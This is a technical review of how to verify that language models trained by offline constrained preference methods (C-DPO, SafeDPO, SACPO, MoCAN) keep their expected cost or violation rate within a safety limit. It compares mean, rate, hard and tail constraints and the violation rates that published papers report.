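# Verifying constraint satisfaction of offline-trained language model policies

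## Why does an offline-trained model's cost have to be measured after training?

Constrained preference training fine-tunes a language model to make its answers as helpful as possible while keeping their cost, a numerical measure of harm, at or below a limit. People provide the training data by comparing pairs of answers to the same question, saying which is more helpful, and marking any that are unsafe. Offline versions of the training save computing by using a fixed file of these comparisons, without scoring new answers every time the model's weights change. But the limit applies to what the finished model will write, and the file contains answers collected before that model existed. Checking whether the model keeps to the limit therefore requires sampling new answers from it and scoring them.

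### Preference data and the two learned scores

A prompt $x$ is the text a user sends, and a response $y$ is the text the model sends back. The theory treats the model as a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Each run samples one response according to these probabilities, so the same policy may refuse a dangerous request once and comply the next time.

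Most work on the constrained problem builds on *Safe RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023). Their crowdworkers labelled responses in two stages. First they marked each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. Then they ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can disagree. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that gives a full and well-structured answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but the one that declines and mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

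The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward model is a network that scores responses, trained to make the recorded helpfulness choices as probable as possible. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding five points to every response to a prompt changes nothing.

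For a cost this freedom would be a serious defect, since a limit of zero means little if the zero can slide up and down. Dai and colleagues therefore trained their cost model $c$ on the safety labels as well as on the rankings:

$$L(c) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w\, c(x,y_w)) + \log \sigma(s_l\, c(x,y_l))\big].$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the more harmful response of the pair, and the sign $s$ is $+1$ for a response labeled unsafe and $-1$ for one labeled safe. The first expectation ranks the responses by harm. The second makes a score above zero mean unsafe, because the loss shrinks as unsafe responses move above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these sign terms as further Bradley-Terry comparisons, each against an imaginary response that has a cost of zero and sits on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

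### The constrained problem

Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions from worked examples. The aim is to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}[c(x,y)] \le C.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours responses that the reference policy rarely gave. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty stops the policy from moving too far from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate,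 and keeps the responses varied.

The constraint applies to the average cost of responses sampled from the policy being trained ($y \sim \pi$). Every change to the policy therefore changes this average, even though the prompts, labels and cost model stay the same.

Dai and colleagues first considered a stricter constraint, that every response should have a cost of at most zero. They found this hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. To solve the averaged version, they used a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ as a weight on harm, so that the policy maximises $r - \lambda c$ (with the KL penalty). If $\lambda$ is too low, the policy breaks the limit, and if it is too high, the policy gives up helpfulness unnecessarily. The right value depends on the cost of the policy that results from it, and the methods first differ in how they handle this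 dependence.

### What the DPO loss contains

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids both the separate reward model and the sampling. Leave the constraint aside for a moment. For a given reward, the policy that maximises reward minus KL penalty has an exact form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

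where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley-Terry model. The model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss for the policy itself. Write $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. Then

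$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The expectation uses only data from the dataset $D$, which includes both responses, and the probabilities that the two policies assign to those stored texts. The policy generates nothing, and $c$ does not appear. Training on harmlessness rankings instead of helpfulness rankings would change which response counts as preferred, but the formula would still have no term for the cost of a new response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that even the KL penalty is only implicit, through the reference model in the denominator of $\rho_\theta$.

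For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and the dataset contains one comparison, between the first two.

| Response | Cost | Reference policy | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, in the dataset | −10 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Rejected, in the dataset | +2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Absent from the dataset | +10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Expected cost | | −1.20 | −5.04 | +8.12 |

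Policies 1 and 2 both favour the preferred response over the rejected one by nine to one, so their DPO losses are identical. Yet one is well within a cost limit of zero and the other is far outside it. Policy 2 is also about four times as far from the reference policy (a KL divergence of 1.18 against 0.29), which the loss does not reflect either.

The example is extreme. With plentiful comparisons covering all three responses, the losses would differ and the intended policy would have the lowest loss. Proofs that DPO-style training solves the constrained problem rely on a similar condition. For instance, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) assumes a dataset large enough, and a fit good enough, to recover the underlying score exactly. Its experiments used 15,000 pairs, many orders of magnitude fewer than the number of possible responses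 to even one prompt.

### What each method measures of its own cost

Safe RLHF estimates cost online. At every training step, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt in the batch, the cost model scores them, and a moving average of the scores serves as the estimate of expected cost. Training raises $\lambda$ when the average is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. The estimate is about as current as it can be, but it still depends on a learned model. On held-out human labels, the sign of the predicted cost correctly classified 95.62% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round of training, and 84.54% and 85.88% in the next two.

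Liu and colleagues' constrained DPO (C-DPO) alternates between offline training and measurement. It runs existing reward and cost models over the stored pairs once. For a given $\lambda$, it relabels each pair so that the response with the higher $r - \lambda c$ is preferred, then trains on the result by ordinary DPO. After this training, the policy answers 1,000 prompts from the training set four times each. The cost model scores the 4,000 new responses, and the gap between their average cost and the limit moves $\lambda$ up or down for the next round. Liu and colleagues say that they would ideally use every prompt and many more responses, but settled on this number to limit computation. After the last round, the algorithm keeps the policy with the highest reward among those whose estimated cost was within the limit. This selection is a reason to measure the cost again on new prompts, since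 among several policies close to the limit it favours those whose 4,000 responses happened to score low.

The rounds are unnecessary if one can work out $\lambda$ in advance. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that the best multiplier minimises

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

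where $h$ is a safety score (the cost with its sign flipped) minus the level that the constraint demands. All the responses in this expression come from the reference policy, which exists before training starts. Their model-based method, MoCAN, draws 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, computes $\lambda$, and then needs a single DPO-style run. The same calculation also yields a forecast of how safe the trained model will be. Huang and colleagues checked the forecast by training models for a range of required safety margins, and reported that it predicted the measured improvement well and that the constraints were "nearly satisfied".

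That is encouraging, but the forecast is about the ideal policy in the formula, which training only approximates. The forecast also depends heavily on rare responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Huang and colleagues use, one extra point of combined score multiplies a response's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the best few of the 128 responses to a prompt dominate the average. This probably explains why they found that the multiplier came out too large with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, particularly for strict margins, whereas around 600 prompts were enough. They also prove that the guaranteed improvement falls short of the required margin by an amount that grows with the safety model's error. They did not report constraint satisfaction for a related method, PeCAN, because it works from human preferences with no reward or safety model and so has no safety score to check.

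Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, considered adjusting $\lambda$ during training but decided against it, because evaluations of a language model are noisy and each adjustment requires another training run. Their method, SACPO, trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, with $\beta/\lambda$ as the KL weight in the second stage. Each stage can use DPO or KTO, an offline method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each response. They tried a wide range of values of $\beta/\lambda$, then had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with the starting one. They also prove a bound on how far a SACPO policy can exceed its limit, but the theorem assumes that the policy has already passed an evaluation with the learned safety function, so a test after training is still needed.

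*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the least information of all, training only on stored preferences and safe-or-unsafe labels, with no cost model and no sampling during training. It returns to the strict constraint on every response. It keeps a pair if the preferred response is safe, swaps the two responses if only the other one is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. It then runs DPO, with an optional margin that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart. Kim, Kim and colleagues prove that the best policy under this scheme gives unsafe responses zero probability, provided that the reference policy gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt.

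A real network gives every response some positive probability, so the trained model can approach this optimum but not reach it, and no quantity in the training run measures the remaining gap. Dropping pairs also removes from training any prompt whose collected responses were all unsafe, and the finished model is plausibly most likely to fail on those prompts.

An offline update does not measure the current policy's cost, and the estimates available come from training prompts, from the reference policy or from stored responses. These estimates can still be informative. C-DPO scores fresh responses between rounds, and MoCAN's forecast held up fairly well. Online training also has a limit, because it controls a learned score on training prompts, which can differ from the harm that people would find in the model's answers to other prompts.

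The online method doesn't guarantee constraint satisfaction either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the existing approaches as validated only empirically. The 2026 paper gives proofs that its own algorithms converge at known rates. These rates describe what happens as iterations, samples and human comparisons accumulate, so a particular saved model still needs checking.

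### The steps of a test after training

The check has six steps, and each can introduce a different error. The final evaluation of C-DPO by Liu and colleagues is an example of this check.

1. Freeze the policy. This means the weights and also the settings for generating text, because the settings change the probabilities. Dai and colleagues sampled at a high temperature (1.2, which makes unlikely words more likely) during training, but plotted the costs of their finished models from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. A result under one setting need not hold under the other, so the test should use the settings that users will get.

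2. Choose the prompts. Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 at random from the test portion of BeaverTails, a public dataset of safety-labelled answers. The expected cost is an average over a particular population of prompts, and a policy can pass on mild questions and fail on hostile ones. Wachi and colleagues went the other way and judged safety on 83 prompts written to provoke unsafe answers. Prompts that also appeared in training can make a policy look safer than it is.

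3. Sample responses. C-DPO's evaluation took five per prompt, each up to 512 tokens (word fragments) long. With few samples, a harmful answer that the policy gives one time in fifty will usually stay out of sight. A length cap can also cut off a response before its harmful part, or before the warning that would have made it acceptable.

4. Score them. The evaluator may be a cost model, a general language model with instructions to judge, or a person, and each makes mistakes. If the mistakes lean in one direction, more samples only make the wrong answer more precise. Liu and colleagues scored with the same cost model that had guided the training, so any blind spot it had during training was still there in the test.

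5. Aggregate the scores, either into an average cost or into a violation rate, the share of responses that the evaluator calls unsafe. An average lets very low scores on harmless answers cancel high scores on harmful ones. The uncertainty is easy to understate as well. Five responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, and treating 10,000 responses to 2,000 prompts as 10,000 independent observations gives an error bar that is too narrow.

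6. Compare the result with the limit. If the rule is simply that the measured average must not exceed the limit, a policy whose true cost lies exactly on the limit will pass about half the time, and so will many that are slightly over it. A stricter rule asks for the upper end of a confidence interval to be within the limit, which makes a lucky pass much less likely but means that a policy has to be somewhat safer than the limit, or the sample large, before it can pass.

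## What does it mean for a policy to satisfy its constraint?

A limit on cost can apply to several quantities, and a policy can meet the limit on one and far exceed it on another. Most constrained training methods limit the average cost, while SafeDPO forbids any unsafe response. Some work on risk constrains the average cost of the worst few per cent of responses. Test results usually include the share of unsafe responses.

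### Mean, rate, hard and tail constraints

In the formulas below, the prompt $x$ comes from the population of test prompts $D$, the response $y$ comes from the policy $\pi$, and a cost above zero means unsafe. The mean constraint is the expected-cost constraint of Safe RLHF and C-DPO:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le C.$$

The rate constraint limits the violation rate to some share $\alpha$, such as 5%:

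$$\mathbb{P}\big(c(x,y) > 0\big) \le \alpha.$$

Only the sign of each cost matters here, so a slightly unsafe answer counts as much as a disastrous one. The hard constraint allows no unsafe response at all:

$$c(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every } y \text{ with } \pi(y \mid x) > 0.$$

The tail constraint limits the average cost of the worst responses, for instance the worst 5%. Its usual form is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure familiar from finance. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, requires the CVaR of the cost to stay at or below a limit. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) applies the measure to diffusion models, the networks behind most image generators. With $\alpha$ for the share of worst responses, its definition becomes

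$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[c] = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(x,y) - \eta,\, 0)\big]\Big\} \le C.$$

The best $\eta$ is the cut-off that separates the worst share $\alpha$ of responses from the rest, and the second term adds that share's average excess over the cut-off. CVaR equals the mean when $\alpha$ is 1 and approaches the cost of the single worst response as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. If the worst 5% of responses have an average cost of at most zero, the overall mean is also at most zero and at most 5% of responses are unsafe.

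Four made-up policies show that a policy can meet some of the requirements and fail others. In these examples, the limit is zero for both the mean and the tail, and 5% for the violation rate.

| Policy | Costs of its responses | Mean | Violation rate | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% at −12, 40% at +15 | −1.20 | 40% | +15.0 |
| B | 98% at −1, 2% at +60 | +0.22 | 2% | +23.4 |
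| C | 97% at −5, 3% at +1 | −4.82 | 3% | −1.4 |
| D | 100% at −0.5 | −0.50 | 0% | −0.5 |

Policy A meets the mean constraint and fails the other three. Its very safe answers offset its harmful ones in the average, but twelve points of safety for one user don't help another who receives a harmful answer. Policy B meets only the rate constraint. Policy C meets everything except the hard constraint, and policy D meets all four even though its mean is worse than A's or C's.

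*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this offsetting of unsafe responses by safe ones "safety compensation". To prevent it, the paper replaces each cost with $\max\{c(x,y), 0\}$, so safe responses add nothing to the average, and the average can be zero only if no response is unsafe. In the paper's experiments, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe in the last steps of Safe RLHF training, compared with a few per batch under the modified constraint.

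The mean constraint has the advantage of accounting for severity, so it catches policy B's rare but very high-cost answers, which the rate constraint misses. It also allows some borderline answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that SafeDPO, which targets the hard constraint, refused more harmless requests than the methods built on average cost, and they suggest that the constraint's strictness is the reason.

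In theory, a policy can get very close to the hard constraint by way of the violation rate. The proof for SafeDPO subtracts a fixed penalty $K$ from the reward of each unsafe response, which lowers the average reward by $K$ times the violation rate. Kim and colleagues show that the best policy then gives unsafe responses a probability of at most $\epsilon$ on every prompt, provided that

$$K \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon},$$

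where $\delta$ is the least probability that the reference policy gives to safe responses on any prompt. For example, suppose that rewards span 10 points, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 1%. A penalty of 11 is then enough for a violation rate below 1%, and a penalty of 12 for a rate below one in a million. These figures are for the exact optimum. The trained SafeDPO model still had a violation rate of about 3% according to a cost model.

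Tail constraints are rarer in work on language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes preference training that maximises the average reward of the worst share of responses rather than of all responses. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports keeping the CVaR of human scores at a target level on held-out data, for the worst half, quarter and tenth of responses. This method requires extra sampling, and more of it when machine ratings agree less with human ones.

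### Published results where the mean and the rate disagree

C-DPO is a real example of a policy whose mean cost meets the limit. Liu and colleagues set the limit at zero and reported the mean and standard deviation of the cost for five models. The table below shows their figures, with a last column added for illustration that gives the share of responses that would score as unsafe if the costs were normally distributed.

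| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost | Unsafe share if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 | 71% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 | 75% |
| C-DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |
| C-DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues count the model with $\lambda = 0.4$ as meeting the limit and call it the optimal policy, since it has the highest reward of the three models with a mean cost below zero. But its mean is only 0.03 standard deviations below zero. Under a normal distribution, nearly half of its responses would be unsafe, and the worst 5% would have an average cost of about 34. (The standard deviation describes the spread of individual responses, which is much larger than the uncertainty in the mean.)

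The true violation rate could be quite different from 49%, because the paper does not give the cost distribution in numbers. Suppose 20% of responses have a cost of +32.8 and the other 80% have a cost of −8.9. The mean is then −0.58 and the standard deviation 16.70, as in the table. Both figures are the same if 80% have a cost of +7.8 and 20% have a cost of −34.0. So the published mean and standard deviation are compatible with a violation rate of 20%, 80%, or many other values.

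Liu and colleagues say that their objective focuses more on the expected cost than on its variance. They also plot the individual costs and note that the model with $\lambda = 0.4$ gives more harmful responses than the one with $\lambda = 1$. One of their sample prompts asks for the steps to smuggle illegal goods across a border. The $\lambda = 1$ model warns of criminal charges and describes how to import goods legally. The $\lambda = 0.4$ model gives the steps, as does Beaver-v1, which has the lowest mean cost of all five models.

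Switching from mean cost to violation rate can change which of two models looks safer. Kim and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with P-SACPO, a variant of the stepwise method SACPO, by scoring one response to each test prompt with a cost model. They reported "harmlessness", which is the mean cost with its sign flipped, and "harmless ratio", which is the share of responses with a cost of at most zero.

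| Model | Harmlessness | Harmless ratio | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SACPO | 4.16 | 85.46% | 14.54% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.63 | 88.97% | 11.03% |

P-SACPO scores better on average than Safe RLHF but produces more unsafe responses. Either its safe responses are further below zero or its unsafe ones are closer to zero, and the two summary figures don't show which. A modest difference would be enough to explain the result. If unsafe responses scored +5 on average for both models, safe ones would need to average about −5.7 for P-SACPO and −4.7 for Safe RLHF.

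The reversal disappeared when GPT-4 scored the responses from 0 to 10, and Safe RLHF was ahead on both measures. The bounded scale may partly explain this, since an exceptionally safe answer cannot score much higher than an ordinary safe one and so does less to offset unsafe answers. GPT-4 may also have scored particular answers differently from the cost model.

A model that Kim and colleagues trained by plain DPO on harmlessness rankings is a clearer example of how a policy can meet a limit on mean cost and still produce many violations. Its mean cost was −3.14, well within a limit of zero, but 24.31% of its responses were unsafe. That percentage is a direct count, whereas the 49% for C-DPO relies on an assumed distribution.

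### Where the zero comes from

Both the mean constraint and the violation rate depend on the cost model's zero point, which comparisons alone do not determine. The shift can be a different amount $f(x)$ for each prompt $x$, so subtracting one constant from all the scores would not correct them.

In the Safe RLHF loss, the safe-or-unsafe labels set the zero point of the cost scale. An annotator labels a response with cost $c$ "unsafe" with probability $\sigma(c)$, so at a cost of zero the two labels are equally likely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses the same construction for control tasks.

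The distance from zero is much harder to interpret. A cost of −10 corresponds to roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance that an annotator calls the response unsafe, and a cost of −20 to about 1 in 485 million. No realistic labelling project could measure the difference, yet when costs are averaged, the second response offsets twice as much harm as the first. The cost reflects how consistently annotators would judge a response, which can differ from how much damage it would do. An answer that all annotators consider mildly unsafe can have a higher cost than a far more dangerous answer on which they disagree.

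Li and colleagues argue that fitting a cost model to comparisons underestimates risk. In tasks such as robot navigation, one collision often leads to others, so a few runs have extremely high costs. The fitted model tends to produce a more symmetric cost distribution with a lower mean, and a policy that breaks the true limit then appears to meet it.

This can happen even when the cost model ranks and labels every case correctly. Suppose nine outcomes in ten have a true cost of −1 and the tenth has a true cost of +20, so the true mean is +1.1. If the learned model gives the tenth outcome a cost of +2, the order and the signs are all correct, but the estimated mean is −0.7. The violation rate is 10% with either set of costs, which is a reason to report it alongside the mean. However, the rate ignores severity, and would still be 10% if the tenth outcome were a hundred times worse.

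Li and colleagues propose a "dead zone" as a remedy. During training, the loss pushes the scores of unsafe cases above a positive value $\delta$ instead of above zero. They prove that this gives the learned distribution a heavier upper tail. It also makes the estimated mean depend on $\delta$, so the choice of $\delta$ partly determines how strict the constraint is. Their experiments used control tasks, where costs build up over many steps. The argument about chains of accidents applies less directly to a single written answer, but the problem of estimating an average from ranks and labels is the same.

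Huang and colleagues avoid the need for a meaningful zero by requiring an improvement over the reference policy. With a safety score $g$ (higher is safer) and a required margin $b$, their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}[g(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[g(x,y)] \ge b.$$

Both policies answer the same prompts, so any amount $f(x)$ added to the scores cancels. The constraint therefore makes sense even for a score learned only from comparisons. The constraint is mathematically equivalent to a fixed threshold, because either can be converted into the other using the reference policy's average score.

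A policy that meets the margin isn't necessarily safe. The starting model in C-DPO's experiments had a mean cost of 10.63. An improvement of 5 points would still leave the mean at 5.63, and only a margin of at least 10.63 would bring it down to zero. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of evaluations that compare the safety of two models, since one can be rated safer simply because the other is poor. A margin is also a condition on an average, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones here too.

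### Averages over kinds of harm

A test set covers many subjects, and a low overall violation rate can hide a high rate on one of them. If subject $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the prompts and has a violation rate $v_k$, the overall rate is $\sum_k w_k v_k$. A policy could give an unsafe answer to every prompt on a subject that makes up 4% of the test set and still meet an overall limit of 5%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts, which the tester chooses.

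Tran and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in models trained with Safe RLHF and SACPO. They took 68 prompts from each of the 66 categories of SALAD-Bench, a collection of questions meant to provoke harmful answers. Two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3, scored the responses, and the results were reported in 16 broader groups. MD-Judge rated at least 88% of SACPO's responses safe in each of 15 groups, but only 55.9% in the adult content group. The unweighted average over the 16 groups is about 92%, so reporting only the average would hide the fact that 44% of responses in one group were rated unsafe.

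The three Safe RLHF models, which were not trained offline, had the same weakness. They answered safely on adult content 53.9%, 77.9% and 62.3% of the time, in each case their lowest score. The model that scored 77.9% was also less helpful than the model it was trained from. The measured size of the problem depends on the classifier. Llama Guard 3 was more lenient and rated 78.9% of SACPO's adult-content responses as safe, but adult content was still SACPO's lowest-scoring group.

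The problem with adult content was hard to predict from the training data or the starting model. Tran and colleagues report that the dataset had about as many examples of adult content as of other categories, and that their quality was not particularly low. The starting model did worse on privacy (22.8% safe) than on adult content (29.9%), but the privacy score rose to 94.1% after SACPO training. A developer who looked only at the starting model would probably have worried more about privacy. This is a good reason to measure each category after training, even when the data look balanced.

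Newer models trained by other methods show similar gaps. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of general-purpose language models, reports that xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of a safety test and below 70 in three others. Grok 3's successor partly closed these gaps. Across the models and safety tests in the study, a model's best and worst categories differed by an average of 16.8 points.

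One response is to give each category its own limit:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(c(x,y) > 0 \mid x \text{ in category } k\big) \le \alpha_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

With separate constraints, a good result on fraud can't make up for a bad one on privacy, and the limits can differ, with a smaller $\alpha_k$ for weapons than for insults. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) build similar constraints into offline training. Their loss sets a separate margin between safer and less safe responses for each category of harm. The margin grows while the model still gives unsafe responses in that category and shrinks once it has improved. In tests on two base models against six other preference-training methods, they report better overall helpfulness and harmlessness, and a smaller gap between the best and worst categories.

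Per-category limits still depend on how finely the tester divides the prompts. Each of the 16 groups in the study by Tran and colleagues can pool several of the 66 original categories, so a group's average can hide a bad category, just as the overall average hides a bad group. Testing all 66 separately would remove that problem but leave only 68 prompts per category, so one unsafe answer would change the measured violation rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

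## What violation rates have been reported?

Most papers on offline constrained training do not count unsafe responses. Kim and colleagues counted them for SafeDPO and for released or retrained versions of rival methods, so most of the violation rates available for SACPO, MoCAN and PeCAN also come from the SafeDPO paper. Wachi and colleagues judged SACPO by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's response to another model's. Huang and colleagues measured MoCAN's gain in average safety score and used win rates for PeCAN. Liu and colleagues reported mean costs for C-DPO.

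Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced primal-dual DPO (PD-DPO) in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*. It trains one policy for helpfulness by ordinary DPO, then a second on harmlessness rankings, using the first policy in place of the reward. Training therefore needs no cost model. They report results as mean costs and GPT-4 win rates.

### The published figures

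In the table below, Alpaca-7B is a seven-billion-parameter instruction-following model, and PKU-SafeRLHF is the public dataset from the Safe RLHF project, which also released the two cost models, "v1.0" and "unified". The symbol $\lambda$ is the weight on safety during training. All percentages come from Kim and colleagues, and the other results come from the papers that introduced the methods.

| Policy | Base model | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Evaluator and threshold | Result |
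|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned further | 798 from PKU-SafeRLHF | 1 | Unified cost model, safe if cost ≤ 0 | 3.13% unsafe |
| SafeDPO | Same | Same 798 | 1 | GPT-4, safe if score > 5 out of 10 | 0% unsafe |
| SafeDPO | Same | 100 from PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | Five people, safe or unsafe | 5.7% unsafe |
| SACPO | Alpaca-7B | Same 798 | 1 | Unified cost model, cost ≤ 0 | 10.40% unsafe |
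| SACPO | Alpaca-7B | Same 798 | 1 | GPT-4, score > 5 | 3.88% unsafe |
| P-SACPO | Alpaca-7B | Same 798 | 1 | Unified cost model, cost ≤ 0 | 14.54% unsafe |
| P-SACPO | Alpaca-7B | Same 798 | 1 | GPT-4, score > 5 | 5.89% unsafe |
| PeCAN, $\lambda = 3.2$ | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF test set | 1 | Unified cost model, cost ≤ 0 | 9.37% unsafe |
| MoCAN, $\lambda = 2$ | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF test set | 1 | Unified cost model, cost ≤ 0 | 50.25% unsafe |
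| MoCAN, $\lambda = 2$ | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF test set | 2 | v1.0 cost model, average gain ≥ 5.4 | Gain of 5.00 to 5.39 |
| PD-DPO, $\lambda = 3$ | Llama 3 8B | PKU-SafeRLHF test set | – | v1.0 cost model, mean cost ≤ 0 | Mean of −13.63 ± 0.45 |
| SACPO | Alpaca-7B | 83 red-team prompts | – | GPT-4, no threshold | Win rate |
| PeCAN | Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF's evaluation prompts | – | GPT-4 Turbo, no threshold | Win rate |

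### What a win rate leaves open

A win rate compares a policy with another model, so it doesn't show whether the policy meets a limit on violations. If the starting model gives detailed instructions for every crime that users ask about, a policy that gives slightly vaguer instructions could win every comparison and still have a violation rate of 100%.

A very safe policy can still win on fewer than half of prompts, and policies with very different violation rates can have similar win rates. GPT-4 rated all of SafeDPO's responses safe, but Kim and colleagues found that they scored higher than the starting model's on only 48.76% of prompts. They tied on another 48.14%, probably because the starting model was already safe on about half of the prompts and scored just as well there. Safe RLHF won on 45.98% of prompts with a violation rate of 3.38%, and DPO for harmlessness won on 39.94% with a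 violation rate of 16.17%.

The judge's instructions also affect the results. SafeDPO's win rate against the same starting model rose to 89.99% with a template that showed GPT-4 both responses at once.

Win rates are more useful for comparing training recipes, as Wachi and colleagues did. The models they trained with DPO for helpfulness and then for safety beat Safe RLHF on both. Using KTO for the safety stage worked much worse, while reversing the order of the two stages usually made little difference.

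SACPO's safety advantage over Safe RLHF is hard to see in the violation rates. Under the unified cost model, SACPO's rate is 10.40% and Safe RLHF's is 11.03%. Under GPT-4 evaluation, Safe RLHF's rate is slightly lower, at 3.38% compared with 3.88% for SACPO. The comparison is inexact because Kim and colleagues trained their own Safe RLHF model, while Wachi and colleagues used the released ones.

### SafeDPO under three evaluators

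The SafeDPO model answered 798 test prompts once each. The unified cost model rated 773 of the answers (96.87%) safe, meaning a cost of zero or below. GPT-4 rated all 798 safe, with scores above five, including the 25 that the cost model had marked unsafe. For the human evaluation, the SafeDPO model answered the last 100 test questions twice each, and five annotators who had passed a screening test judged 94.3% of the responses safe.

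The 94.3% figure must be an average over the annotators' 1,000 labels, since 94.3% of 200 responses is not a whole number. It implies 57 "unsafe" labels. These could come from 57 responses that one annotator each marked unsafe, or from a dozen that nearly all the annotators did.

With a limit of 5% on the violation rate, SafeDPO would pass according to the cost model and GPT-4 but fail according to the annotators. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since the annotators saw responses to only 100 of them. Kim and colleagues also tested several baselines:

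| Baseline | Unsafe by cost model | Unsafe by GPT-4 | Unsafe by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.51% | 46.99% | 57.0% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 62.41% | 56.64% | – |
| DPO for helpfulness, safe preferred responses only | 50.25% | 41.35% | – |
| DPO for harmlessness | 24.31% | 16.17% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 11.03% | 3.38% | 6.8% |

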